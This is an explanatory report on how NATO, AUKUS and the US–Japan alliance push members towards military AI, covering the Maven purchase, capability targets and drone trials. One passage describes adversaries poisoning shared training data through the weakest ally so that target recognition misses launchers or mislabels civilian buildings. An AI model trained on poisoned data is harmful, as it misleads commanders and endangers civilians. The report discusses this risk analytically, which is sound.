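# Alliance Interoperability and the Adoption of Military AI

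## What interoperability means and why AI raises the question

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to operate together. It depends on equipment, procedures, people and information, and military alliances have worked at it for decades. Governments now also give it as a reason to adopt artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks normally requiring human intelligence. In November 2019 a US congressional commission on AI and national security warned that coalitions would fight less effectively if allies did not coordinate on AI early. In September 2026 the British and American defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomy. According to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), the partnership will focus on "trusted and interoperable" capabilities.

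### The layers of interoperability

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) officially defines interoperability as the ability of allies to act together "coherently, effectively and efficiently" towards their objectives (*Interoperability*, 2023). NATO adds that allies do not necessarily need the same equipment, but their equipment must be able to connect and exchange data and services. It divides interoperability into technical, procedural and human dimensions, with information running through all of them.

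*Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the technical layer with French observers who spot an enemy formation and send its position to Spanish artillery. If the Spanish guns cannot use the format, they miss the enemy or hit friendly troops. Procedures can fail even when the equipment works. Allies who disagree about who may authorise a strike can block one that should go ahead or approve one that should not. The human layer covers language and trust, including whether a subordinate feels able to raise concerns about a foreign officer's order.

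The information layer concerns whether data is intact, what standard it follows and which channels carry it. Suppose two allied patrol aircraft photograph the same ship, and one crew logs it in metres as a frigate while the other logs it in feet as an escort. Even if both files arrive intact, software that merges them may count two ships. Posey and Stenzel (2024), in *Technology and Trust*, also point to the political complication of national caveats, the limits members set on what their forces may do in a joint operation. Some caveats restrict what data a member will share, so a common cloud store needs "gates" for some files while others flow freely.

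Specialists disagree about which layer of interoperability deserves most attention. Deni and colleagues write that units in the field often call the technical layer the hardest, and secure voice and data links have long troubled NATO. Posey and Stenzel, an American naval commander and a German colonel, want NATO to concentrate on the human layer, because trust comes from training together and a network can't supply it. Nobody can yet settle the disagreement with numbers, because NATO has no standard format for interoperability data and no common tool for assessing interoperability. An official who hears that a purchase will "improve interoperability" therefore has no agreed alliance-wide scale for checking the claim.

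### Exchanging data and sharing equipment

NATO defines four levels of interoperability. At level 0, forces are not interoperable. At level 1, "deconflicted", they work in the same area towards a common goal but interact little. At level 2, "compatible", no prohibitive barrier stops them from operating together. At level 3, "integrated", they share networks, capabilities, procedures and language. Deni and colleagues assume that the multinational battlegroups on NATO's eastern flank need level 3. They think level 1 may be enough for disaster relief in a low-threat area, and they warn that a high level can be unnecessary or even undesirable.

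Interchangeability is a more demanding aim than interoperability. In 2022 Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, called for the members of AUKUS, the technology partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, to move towards it. *Making the AUKUS partners interchangeable takes a defence ecosystem* (The Strategist, 2024) explains that any partner could then bring into service and operate what another had acquired. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, uses armoured vehicles to illustrate the difference. Interoperable Australian and American units drive similar but not identical vehicles and can fight side by side because their doctrine and command systems are aligned. Interchangeable units have the same vehicles, doctrine, training and logistics. The article acknowledges that experts have not agreed on what interchangeability means.

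With AI, how much one country takes on from another depends on whether they exchange results or share a model. Two allies can each run their own software and exchange only results, such as a list of detected vehicles with coordinates, much as allied aircraft already exchange tracks over the Link 16 data link. If one ally instead runs the other's model, it also takes on that model's training data, its errors and its dependence on the supplier for updates. If the shared model overlooks a certain type of launcher, both armies will miss it, without the obvious sign of failure that a jammed rifle gives. NATO's definition of interoperability requires only the exchange of data and services, so one ally's use of a particular AI product does not in itself oblige others to buy it.

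### The kinds of military AI

Decision support systems and target recognition software are among the kinds of military AI that matter most for alliances. Decision support systems gather and analyse military data and suggest options to a commander. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces use and NATO's military command bought in 2025. Target recognition software picks out objects in images or other sensor data. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives two early cases: the Pentagon's Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video, and Japan's plan to equip its P-1 patrol aircraft with AI that identifies ships.

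Uncrewed vehicles use AI to move and act without constant direction from an operator. Australia is spending $1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Shark undersea vehicles, and the Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) lists sea mines, supply caches and small aircraft among the loads that such vehicles could carry. Some of the new payloads went to an AUKUS exercise off San Diego that October. Language models generate and summarise text, and a headquarters can use one to condense reports, translate between allied languages or draft a plan. Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan of the Washington think tank CSIS caution in *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* that AI models often produce output that is biased, or plausible but wrong.

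In practice, these kinds of AI are used together. An uncrewed boat may carry target recognition software that sends its detections to a decision support system, which uses a language model to write a summary for the commander. Lin-Greenberg accordingly treats AI as an "enabler" of other military capabilities rather than a capability in itself.

### Why these systems depend on allied data

A rifle needs compatible ammunition, and a tank needs fuel, spare parts and a radio on the right frequency. Once allies have agreed on these, operating the equipment together requires little from their intelligence services. AI systems also need data, first for training and then for use. Lin-Greenberg explains that an image classifier meant to recognise surface-to-air missile sites must first be trained on many pictures of known sites to learn how they differ from other facilities. It then needs a steady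 supply of new imagery in a format it can read. An ally may be better placed than anyone else to collect either kind of data because of where its bases are or where its aircraft fly.

This data is also the kind that states guard most closely. Allies usually give each other finished intelligence, such as briefings and reports, and leave out technical details that could reveal how they got it. Training and running AI may require raw files in far larger quantities, with metadata such as the spectral signatures of images or the characteristics of intercepted signals. An ally could use these to work out what the sender's sensors can and cannot do. The United States has had trouble pooling data even within its own armed forces, where drone video is stored on separate networks in different formats and contractors claim ownership of much of the data their sensors collect.

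Sharing data also carries the risk of "poisoning", in which an adversary inserts false or flawed examples. The adversary will probably target the ally with the weakest defences. That ally's corrupt records could then cause target recognition software across the alliance to miss a launcher or label a civilian building as military.

Some military AI systems depend on allied data more than others. An undersea vehicle on a survey route can do much of its work alone, whereas a decision support system is useful because it combines data from many sensors. Models pretrained on huge public collections of text and images have also spread since Lin-Greenberg wrote. They probably reduce the amount of allied data needed for training, but they don't reduce the need for live data. Reynolds and Atalan argue that NATO commanders may base decisions on old or irrelevant information if the relevant data does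 not reach the system when and where they need it.

### The three alliances

NATO, founded in 1949, has 32 members and decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up a common decision. Its members keep their own forces and buy most of their own equipment. To make these forces and equipment compatible, the alliance writes standardization agreements (STANAGs), which each member chooses whether to ratify and apply. Posey and Stenzel counted 1,149 of them on the website of NATO's standardization office.

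AUKUS began in September 2021. The Australian Department of Defence describes it as a partnership for sharing technology and capability, with two pillars. Pillar I will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is joint work on advanced technology in six areas, one of which is autonomy and AI, and its stated aim is to make the three militaries better able to operate together. In May 2026 the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. Deliveries start in 2027, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). So far, Pillar II has been better at running trials than at putting equipment into service. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief for the Australian defence think tank ASPI, Bryce Barros argues that a successful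 experiment does not by itself get equipment to military users.

The US–Japan alliance rests on a bilateral security treaty, and each country commands its own forces. Under the 2015 defence guidelines, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries act "through their respective chains-of-command". Prime Minister Kishida Fumio told Japan's parliament in January 2023 that he was not considering sharing or transferring command authority. Isobe Koichi, a retired Japanese general, quotes him in CSIS's *Japan’s Perspective on Command and Control Issues in the Japan-U.S. Alliance* and concludes that the allies will build a mechanism for coordination and not a single headquarters. In South Korea, by contrast, South Korean and American forces come under one combined command in wartime. Japan created a permanent joint command for its own services in March 2025. On 1 December 2026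 US Forces Japan announced that a modernised coordination centre was fully operational. 羅 (2026) reported in *美日作戰協調中心啟用 美軍全天值勤*, on a Taiwanese news site, that staff from both countries work there from the same picture of events, using common communications and data formats. This alliance's interoperability therefore depends largely on how well two separate commands exchange information.

### Haves and have-nots

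Martin Dufour asked in a 2018 NATO Defense College brief whether AI would challenge interoperability, and Lin-Greenberg gave the first full statement of the problem two years later. Lin-Greenberg observes that allies will not adopt AI at the same speed. Some have technology firms, money and defence bureaucracies able to absorb new systems, while many of NATO's poorer members have spent their budgets on replacing Cold War equipment. Public opinion can hold back even a rich country. In one survey, 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, against 52 per cent of Americans. Lin-Greenberg grants that such weapons are distinct from AI but notes that the public often conflates the two.

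The result is an alliance of AI "haves" and "have-nots", which harms the alliance by disrupting burden-sharing, the division of military work among members. If AI becomes necessary for fighting, the have-nots can contribute less and the haves must do more. The haves may resent this, and the alliance as a whole may have fewer useful forces to send.

Lin-Greenberg cites NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo as a precedent. Many members had few precision-guided munitions, the bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target, and their crews often lacked the training to use them, so a few allies carried out most of the campaign. Lin-Greenberg adds that in a larger war an alliance might need every member's contribution to keep going.

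Kosovo is good evidence that a gap in technology can become a gap in contribution among allies who agree on the war. It is a weaker guide to the remedy, because a member short of guided bombs could buy them and train its pilots, while a member short of AI may also need data that its allies do not want to release. The prediction also depends on AI becoming a necessity. Until then, Lin-Greenberg writes, allies that have AI could specialise in it while others contribute in other ways. Lin-Greenberg argues from alliance theory and past cases, and calls the article a first step and a framework for later testing.

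The article also gives reasons to think that alliances can cope. In Afghanistan, forces from more than three dozen states arrived with computer networks that could barely communicate, so NATO planners set up intelligence-sharing agreements and a common system, the Afghan Mission Network. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that building a shared network is far easier than making AI interoperable. Small countries do not have to lag behind their allies, either. Estonia, whose conventional forces are weak, used its expertise in cyber warfare to win a leading part in shaping NATO's cyber warfare doctrine.

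A defence ministry in a country that lags behind its allies in AI faces interoperability pressure, the push to adopt a technology because allies use it, apart from any benefit the country would gain alone. NATO's own language adds to this pressure. "Useful innovation must be capable of connecting to the wider Alliance," according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO’s Military Power* (2026). But this requires only that any AI a country adopts can connect with its allies' systems, not that the country adopt AI, and ministries have many other reasons to want it. Yielding to the pressure also carries a risk. UNSW (2026), writing about Australia, warns that a country that comes to rely on allied intelligence and technology may find it practically difficult to stay out of a later operation, even if it keeps the legal right to refuse.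 This leaves the question of how strongly alliances push their members towards AI.

The other question is whether the same pressure to connect could also spread safety rules. A country that accepts an ally's data format in order to connect might, for the same reason, accept the ally's accuracy test or its rule about who can stop a strike. NATO adopted principles for responsible military AI in 2021, but Reynolds and Atalan point out that it has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards. Could the need to stay connected partly make up for that?

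## Finding out what NATO asks of its members

NATO cannot order a member to buy a particular AI product, but it has several ways of making requests, some far more binding on governments than others. An official who reads in a procurement file that a system "meets a NATO requirement" has to find out which kind of requirement the author meant and read its text.

### Sorting the demands by binding force

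The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 is the most binding of NATO's documents and the least specific. In Article 3, members undertake to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". The article doesn't mention equipment, so a government can meet it with tanks, conscripts or software. Article 5, the promise of mutual defence, doesn't mention equipment either, and leaves each member to take the action it deems necessary.

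The other demands rest on weaker legal ground but are often more detailed.

| Source of the demand | What the member has accepted | What happens if it does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A legal duty to keep up its capacity to resist attack | The treaty sets no penalty |
| Capability target | To take the target into its national defence plans | A written assessment, which the other allies discuss |
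| STANAG | Nothing until it ratifies; then, to apply the standard | Its forces may fail to connect with others |
| Summit pledge | A political promise by its head of government | Criticism from allies |
| System that NATO owns | Use by its own staff in NATO headquarters | Its national systems may not exchange data with NATO's |
| Exercise | The technical conditions for taking part | A smaller role, or manual workarounds |

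Spending promises count as summit pledges. In 2025 members promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP a year on defence and related investment by 2035. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* presents innovation as an important part of that promise, but no share of the money is reserved for AI, so the target doesn't require members to buy AI software.

### How the planning cycle produces a target

NATO sets capability targets through the NATO Defence Planning Process, a four-year cycle of five steps. Angus Lapsley and Pierre Vandier, senior NATO officials responsible for defence planning and for developing future forces, wrote about it in *Why NATO’s Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance* (2025). They expected the targets due that summer to shape national defence policies for two decades.

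The first step is political guidance, which defines the number, size and kind of operations the alliance should be able to run. Ministers approved the current guidance in February 2023, according to Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares future forces. In the second step, that command and Allied Command Operations (ACO), which runs operations, turn the guidance into one list for the whole alliance, the Minimum Capability Requirements.

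The third step divides the list among the members. The two commands draft a package of targets for each country, with priorities and dates, based on the principles of fair burden-sharing and "reasonable challenge". NATO's civilian staff then take over, and the allies examine the packages together. NATO relaxes its usual consensus rule at this stage to "consensus minus one", so a country cannot veto its own package if all the others support it. Defence ministers adopt the packages and agree to include the targets in national planning, as they last did in June 2025.

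In the fourth step, which runs continuously, NATO helps members fill the gaps, for example by setting up multinational projects. The fifth step, a review of results, happens twice in each cycle.

NATO sets capability targets by consensus minus one, which makes them the nearest thing it has to an instruction. The commands write the targets "in capability terms", with room for new solutions, and do not name products or ask for like-for-like replacement. A target might call for a brigade headquarters that can share a digital map of the battlefield with its neighbours, but it would not specify Palantir's map. NATO also describes national capability development as a "sovereign responsibility".

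NATO classifies the individual packages, so press reports are a poor guide to them. An official who hears that "Maven is a NATO target" should ask the ministry's planners for the target's wording and check whether another product, or an upgrade of one the army already owns, would also meet the target.

### When a member misses a target

If a country has a target to field that brigade headquarters by 2030 and its army falls four years behind, the delay first shows up in the Defence Planning Capability Survey. Every member uses this survey to report its forces, plans and spending every two years. NATO's staff write a detailed analysis of the reply. The strategic commands add a statement on how the country's plans affect what NATO's top operational commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, can do.

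A shorter overview then goes to the Defence Policy and Planning Committee, where the other allies examine it. Consensus minus one applies again, so the late country cannot remove the criticism on its own. The approved overview becomes part of the NATO Capability Report, which defence ministers normally endorse in June of even-numbered years.

The formal process includes no fine, suspension or loss of protection for a member that misses a target. The member can expect an uncomfortable meeting, an offer of help and probably the same target in the next cycle.

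Harsher consequences have come from outside NATO's planning process. Around the Hague summit of June 2025, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that Spain could meet its targets by spending 2.1 per cent of GDP, while NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said it would need to spend 3.5 per cent. The planning process had no way to settle the dispute, and President Trump threatened to punish Spain through trade.

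An AI shortfall may be easier to hide than a missing tank battalion. Reviewers can count tanks, but without an agreed scale for interoperability, a country can report that its new software "contributes to" a target, and the staff are unlikely to show otherwise. A ministry that wants a particular AI system can also describe it as the answer to a target that five other systems would meet.

The cycle is also slow compared with AI development. Allied Command Transformation had planned to set the current targets in 2024, but ministers adopted them in 2025. The targets are based on political guidance from early 2023, before most armed forces had tried a language model. NATO normally reviews this guidance every four years, so the next review is due in 2027. Until then, officials will learn little about NATO's newest AI demands from the targets.

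### The Ankara declaration

The most recent statement by NATO's leaders is *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 8 July. Paragraph 3 includes the sentence "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." Vendors and ministries will quote it often, so it is worth reading carefully.

The verbs in the AI sentence describe work already under way. Where the leaders meant to bind themselves, they "commit to" expanding manufacturing capacity and "pledge" €70 billion in military equipment, assistance and training for Ukraine in 2026. Unlike the Ukraine pledge, the AI sentence has no amount or year, and no body is responsible for carrying it out.

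"We" could mean the alliance as an organisation or each of its 32 members. If it means the alliance, the sentence was true before anyone signed it and required nothing further of any member, because NATO's military command was already running AI models inside Maven.

The phrase "interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud" is just as open to interpretation. A cloud is a set of remote computers that store and process data for many users, and "warfighting" distinguishes this one from office systems. "Interoperable" could mean one cloud that every member joins or several national clouds that exchange data. A country with its own data centres would prefer the second reading, which the text allows. The declaration does not specify a supplier, purpose or accuracy test for the "powerful AI models", and it does not mention human control.

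The sentence just before it matters more in practice. The leaders say there that they are investing to "deliver our capability targets in all domains", and they list uncrewed systems and "cutting edge technologies" among the areas. That ties those areas to the planning process, in which each member faces a review. An official should therefore look first for uncrewed systems in the country's own package, and treat the cloud sentence as a sign of the direction the 2027 guidance may take.

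The declaration does not oblige a member to buy anything with AI in it, but it could affect a purchase indirectly. Leaders promised to keep working to remove defence trade barriers among allies, and an American company that loses to a domestic bidder might cite that promise as a political argument, though no rule backs it.

Readers can also confuse the warfighting cloud with a network that NATO bought the day before. On 7 July, NATO's communications agency signed a contract with Accenture for the Protected Business Network, a cloud network for classified work (NATO, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the contract is worth up to 200 million euros over seven years and covers about 29,000 users. NATO is the customer, and the contract gives members nothing to install at home.

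### How NATO bought Maven

NATO also bought Maven for itself, but Maven has put much more pressure on members than the business network has. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's networks, finalised the contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement, one of the fastest in NATO's history, and ACO expected to start using the system within 30 days. Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), called the speed "insane by defence standards". Sylvia said that software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is typically out of date by then.

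NATO probably bought the product quickly partly because it already worked. It grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) recounts how Google, the first contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million, and the ceiling later rose to almost $1.3 billion.

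The whole purchase took place between two steps of the planning cycle, so a ministry that followed only that process would have missed the alliance's largest AI decision. NATO outlined the requirement in about September 2024 and acquired the system in March 2025, three months before ministers adopted the new capability targets.

NATO then spread the system through exercises. Staff first used it in Steadfast Deterrence in May 2025. That August, more than 100 people trained as users or developers of the system at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs Task Force Maven at NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, described the next exercise, Steadfast Duel, as the first real test. It was also the first NATO exercise to train all three joint force commands, in Brunssum, Naples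 and Norfolk, at the same time.

Security accreditation was also quick. Maven needed it to run on NATO's classified network, and received initial approval in six months and full approval in a year. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, compares this with US networks, where accreditation can take 18 months. That is the slow end of the US range, so the typical difference is probably smaller. The approval also covers only the protection of secrets, so an accredited system can still misidentify targets.

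NATO's Maven reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NCIA confirmed that it met all of ACO's requirements. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, gives the same date. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published at the end of November, still credits it only with "initial operating capability", an earlier milestone. For an official, this difference matters less than the word "technical", because meeting ACO's requirements does not show how well a staff of several nationalities makes decisions with the system.

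By June, David's team of eight had connected 15 systems to Maven in under a year, and users had built about 50 applications on it. Maven had more than 10,000 users by the middle of 2026. In July, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал relayed a report in The Times that NATO was using Maven to track Russian troops, in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*.

### Access, data and the "frozen middle"

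Forces News reports that all 32 members have access to Maven, but that access is through NATO. Everyone in ACO can use the system, including a Portuguese or Latvian officer posted to SHAPE, and NATO plans to extend it to the rest of its organisation. This does not give a national brigade headquarters in Lisbon or Riga its own copy.

In return, NATO wants data from its members. Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave, who leads on Maven and data at SHAPE, describes one use in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, a set of slides for an operations research conference. AI tools clean the "unclean" data from all 32 nations, and a commander can then ask a language model which forces are ready to carry out a plan. The results help to decide which forces to call on. The planning process covers similar questions every two years, but NATO can use Maven to revisit them whenever the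 data changes. A country whose records arrive late or in an odd format may look less ready than it is.

Members can attach conditions to what they send. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gives the example of a commercial satellite image that a country has marked "not for targeting". A tag in the image's metadata can keep it out of the targeting software, so nobody has to remember the restriction. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn found coalitions tracking such caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", so a working tag would be an improvement.

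The tags depend on standards. David has said that NATO's Maven complies with STANAG 4774, which sets out how to write a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778, which sets out how to bind the label to a file. If a country's system does not produce such labels, someone has to add them by hand or trust NATO's staff to label the files correctly. A ministry can require support for both agreements in a contract with any supplier.

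Some NATO staff have been slow to take up Maven. David, the programme director, told Forces News that the generals and admirals understood the need, but that the "frozen middle", officers of David's own rank, would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". David called that thinking dangerous. The account doesn't include these officers' own reasons. Habit is surely one, but a colonel who will answer for a plan may also want to know how the software reached its suggestion. Even Vice Admiral Morley, who had seen the system at work, sounded careful. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Morley told Janes as the rollout reached NATO's operational headquarters.

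### Which members have bought Maven themselves

Poland's defence ministry signed a contract on 27 November 2026 worth about $300 million for five years' use of Maven, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) also reports the signing. The Polish version, code-named Saturn, will combine data from drones, satellites and radars, detect and classify objects, and help indicate targets.

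NATO's demand for interoperability was one of several criteria in Poland's decision to buy an American system. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026), citing a military publisher under the defence ministry, reports that evaluators examined how well the product would work with NATO's operational and strategic commands and what Polish forces needed for command, reconnaissance and targeting. The special services checked the software. Earlier that month, campaigners had marched to the presidential palace to demand an independent public audit and a parliamentary debate before any contract was signed.

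Other members have done without Palantir's software or looked for alternatives, without breaking any NATO rule. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Germany's armed forces do not use the software, despite Palantir's assurance that neither the company nor Washington can switch off NATO's system. The French army tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in June 2026. AFCEA quotes General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, asking whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for a European alternative to Palantir within two years.

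A list of national users should identify them by product, not by supplier. Britain's defence ministry, for example, has bought Palantir software for years, but a Palantir contract is not necessarily for Maven, and only a Maven contract is much evidence of a common system with NATO.

### OpenAI's models and the Tallinn exercise

NATO has also adopted AI in its cyber defences. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was working with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models. The models help defenders review software, investigate suspicious activity, and find and fix weaknesses. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, so the figure measures the volume of text processed, not the number of attacks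 stopped.

The same month, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026). An agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) identifies the exercise as Crossed Swords, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence organised in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. Participants also evaluated the agents they had built, with an emphasis on human oversight.

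The arrangement puts no duty on members. The cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland have their own access to OpenAI's models, separate from NATO's, and their reason for wanting it has little to do with allies. AI models can help find software flaws, which would interest any national cyber agency, inside NATO or not. When two EU bodies used several companies' models to review 27 software projects, the projects' maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 suspected flaws.

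Crossed Swords may matter more in the long run than the token count, because operators who learn in Tallinn to build agents with one company's tools will go home knowing those tools best. The same happens with Maven, which NATO now uses to write exercise scripts and generate the opposing side's responses.

### The Eastern Flank Deterrence Line

Some requests come from commanders, outside the planning process. General Christopher Donahue, commander of both US Army Europe and Africa and NATO's Allied Land Command, made one at a conference in Wiesbaden in July 2025. His plan, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, begins in the Baltic states and aims to use land forces to deter a Russian attack. He asked allies for common launchers, standardised data systems, and coordination through a shared cloud. Maven, which the US Army and NATO both had by then, closely fits the description of the data system.

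Allies are used to requests for equipment such as launchers, and everyone can see whether an army has bought them. The data request goes further. If a Lithuanian radar is to guide a strike by another country's launcher, Lithuania has to release its tracks while they are fresh, in a form the other country's software can use. David described similar work when he told a Brussels audience that the task force was building a multinational "sensor-shooter kill chain" (the sequence from detecting a target to hitting it) in all the member countries.

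Donahue's plan has no legal force of its own, since national governments ratify standards and set their own budgets. Countries on the eastern flank still find his request hard to refuse, because he also commands the American troops they most want beside them in a war. An official there should ask for the request in writing, with the data types and formats specified, and check which parts already appear in the country's capability targets. NATO will assess the country on those parts. The rest is negotiable. For instance, a government can agree to share air tracks before it agrees to share targeting data.

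### Rules, and the cost of staying outside

One way to tell a rule from a pressure is to look at what happens when a government refuses. If it declines a STANAG it has never ratified, or a national copy of Maven, no NATO body has grounds to complain. If it ignores an adopted capability target, NATO complains in writing and does so again every two years. Security accreditation has the most immediate effect of all NATO's demands, because a system without it cannot operate on NATO's classified network. Poland's ministry has accordingly promised that Saturn will protect classified data with certified safeguards that follow NATO's guidelines.

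The remaining pressure on members comes from the disadvantages of staying out. A country that stays out of Maven keeps its vote and its place in the command structure, and its officers at SHAPE still use the system. But its own headquarters may need a technical bridge to NATO's picture of the battlefield, or staff to copy information across. This is a nuisance during an exercise, but in a fast air campaign it could mean acting on information several minutes old.

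How much this matters depends on the country. France can afford to build Arcadia and test it in a NATO exercise. A country with a small army and no defence software industry may find that connecting a separate system costs more than buying the common one, so the pressure may feel much like a rule. Even for such a country, supporting NATO's data labels and formats is the cheaper first step.

The accreditation rule shows that NATO can refuse to connect a system, and that governments will plan their purchases to avoid being refused. So far the alliance has used this power to protect secrets, and it has no equivalent rule for blocking a system that is secure but misidentifies targets.

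## Finding out what AUKUS and the US–Japan alliance ask

Neither AUKUS nor the US–Japan alliance sets capability targets for its members or has a review like NATO's for those that fall behind. An official in Canberra or Tokyo has to look for the alliance's demands in less obvious places, such as the technical conditions for joining a trial or the security level a cloud service needs before it can hold American files. In AUKUS, the pressure to adopt AI comes mostly through joint trials and the software the partners share in them. In the US–Japan alliance, it comes through the links between two separate commands and through security requirements.

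*Impact and effort*, a 2026 policy brief from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, reports that in September 2024 the AUKUS partners named four operational problems to guide Pillar II's requirements. One is how to keep forces supplied under attack. A problem that broad leaves nearly all the details open, and they are settled in trials. A drone can take full part in a trial only if it accepts the partners' commands and sends data in a form their software can read, so the people who supply the common software end up writing much of the specification.

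### From Upavon to Salisbury Plain

On 28 April 2023, officials from the three countries watched drones at Upavon Airfield in southern England fly a reconnaissance mission with AI that the partners had developed together. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) claimed several world firsts for the trial. The partners exchanged AI models between their aircraft and retrained models in flight "at the edge", meaning on equipment close to the sensor rather than in a distant data centre.

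A British model will run on an Australian drone only if the drone's computer and camera are compatible with it. Retraining gives a model new examples so that it recognises something it has been missing, such as a vehicle under unfamiliar camouflage. It can also make the model worse at things it used to get right, so engineers normally compare the old and new versions on the same test images. The department's announcement includes no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining, and it doesn't compare how a model performs on its own country's aircraft and on a partner's.

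The partners brought this work to the Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technology (RAAIT) trials at the US Army's multinational Project Convergence exercises. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes one mission. A British RedKite drone searched for opposing forces, adjusting its search as data came in, and a second drone took high-resolution pictures to confirm what the RedKite had found. The results went to an operations centre, where an "AI officer" checked them and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to make a simulated strike. A plug-in for the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application, connected the steps.

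The trials aimed to shorten the time between detecting a target and responding, but GPS World's account doesn't include the mission's duration, the false-alarm rate, the number of detections the officer rejected, or the officer's nationality. An official would need all of these to judge whether the check was real.

Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said that each nation used to train its own models on its own data for its own platforms. Under RAAIT, the partners can use "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms". An Australian drone could fly with an American model trained on British images, and any mistakes in those images would carry over to the drone.

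The US Air Force Research Laboratory then made plans to distribute the plug-in more widely. If it does, allies who want to join strikes organised this way will need the map application and the plug-in, whether or not they are a formal standard.

In October 2024, the partners remotely controlled each other's vehicles. Operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. The Australian Department of Defence lists this among the successes of Maritime Big Play, the AUKUS series of exercises with uncrewed vessels and aircraft.

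At Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia in July 2025, the partners used RAAIT technology on air, land and sea vehicles to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland. A military headquarters directed the simulated strikes. An Australian P-8A patrol aircraft also carried AUKUS algorithms for the first time. The algorithms analysed data from the three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea. The department reported that the algorithms found submarines faster than human operators could alone.

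Submarine hunting requires accuracy as well as speed, because crews would soon learn to ignore even a fast program if it kept mistaking whales for submarines. The department's account gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measure of the time saved. It does show that the three navies had agreed on a way to pool their sonobuoy data, which an ally with different buoys would have to match.

At the Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, the partners flew drones and shared mission and sensor data through a common command hub. The department describes the exchange as "near real-time" but gives no figure for the delay or for how much data failed to arrive.

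The partners may well hold such figures in classified reports. An official with clearance should ask for them before citing a trial in a purchase file, because the public accounts show that the systems connected but include very little about how well the AI worked.

### Maritime Big Play and the shared control software

Most of the trials could end without committing anyone to anything, but the plans for Maritime Big Play in 2026 would do more to shape what each navy buys. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026), published in February, gives the aim as a "cohesive trilateral fleet of uncrewed systems". The plans include shared command-and-control software, a common baseline for autonomy, and a test and reference environment for simulations.

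The navy's description of the software, "a shared approach" that will create "a common system", could mean two quite different arrangements. Three separate control programs could exchange orders in an agreed format, in which case Australia could keep whatever program its Ghost Sharks already use. But "a common system" suggests that everyone would use one program, and then it would matter a great deal who supplies it and who approves the updates. The announcement doesn't name a supplier.

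The autonomy baseline is just as unsettled. It could be a list of things every vehicle must be able to do, such as heading home when it loses contact, or software that every vehicle must run. An official about to order underwater vehicles should get the draft first, since changing a vehicle after delivery usually costs more than changing the contract.

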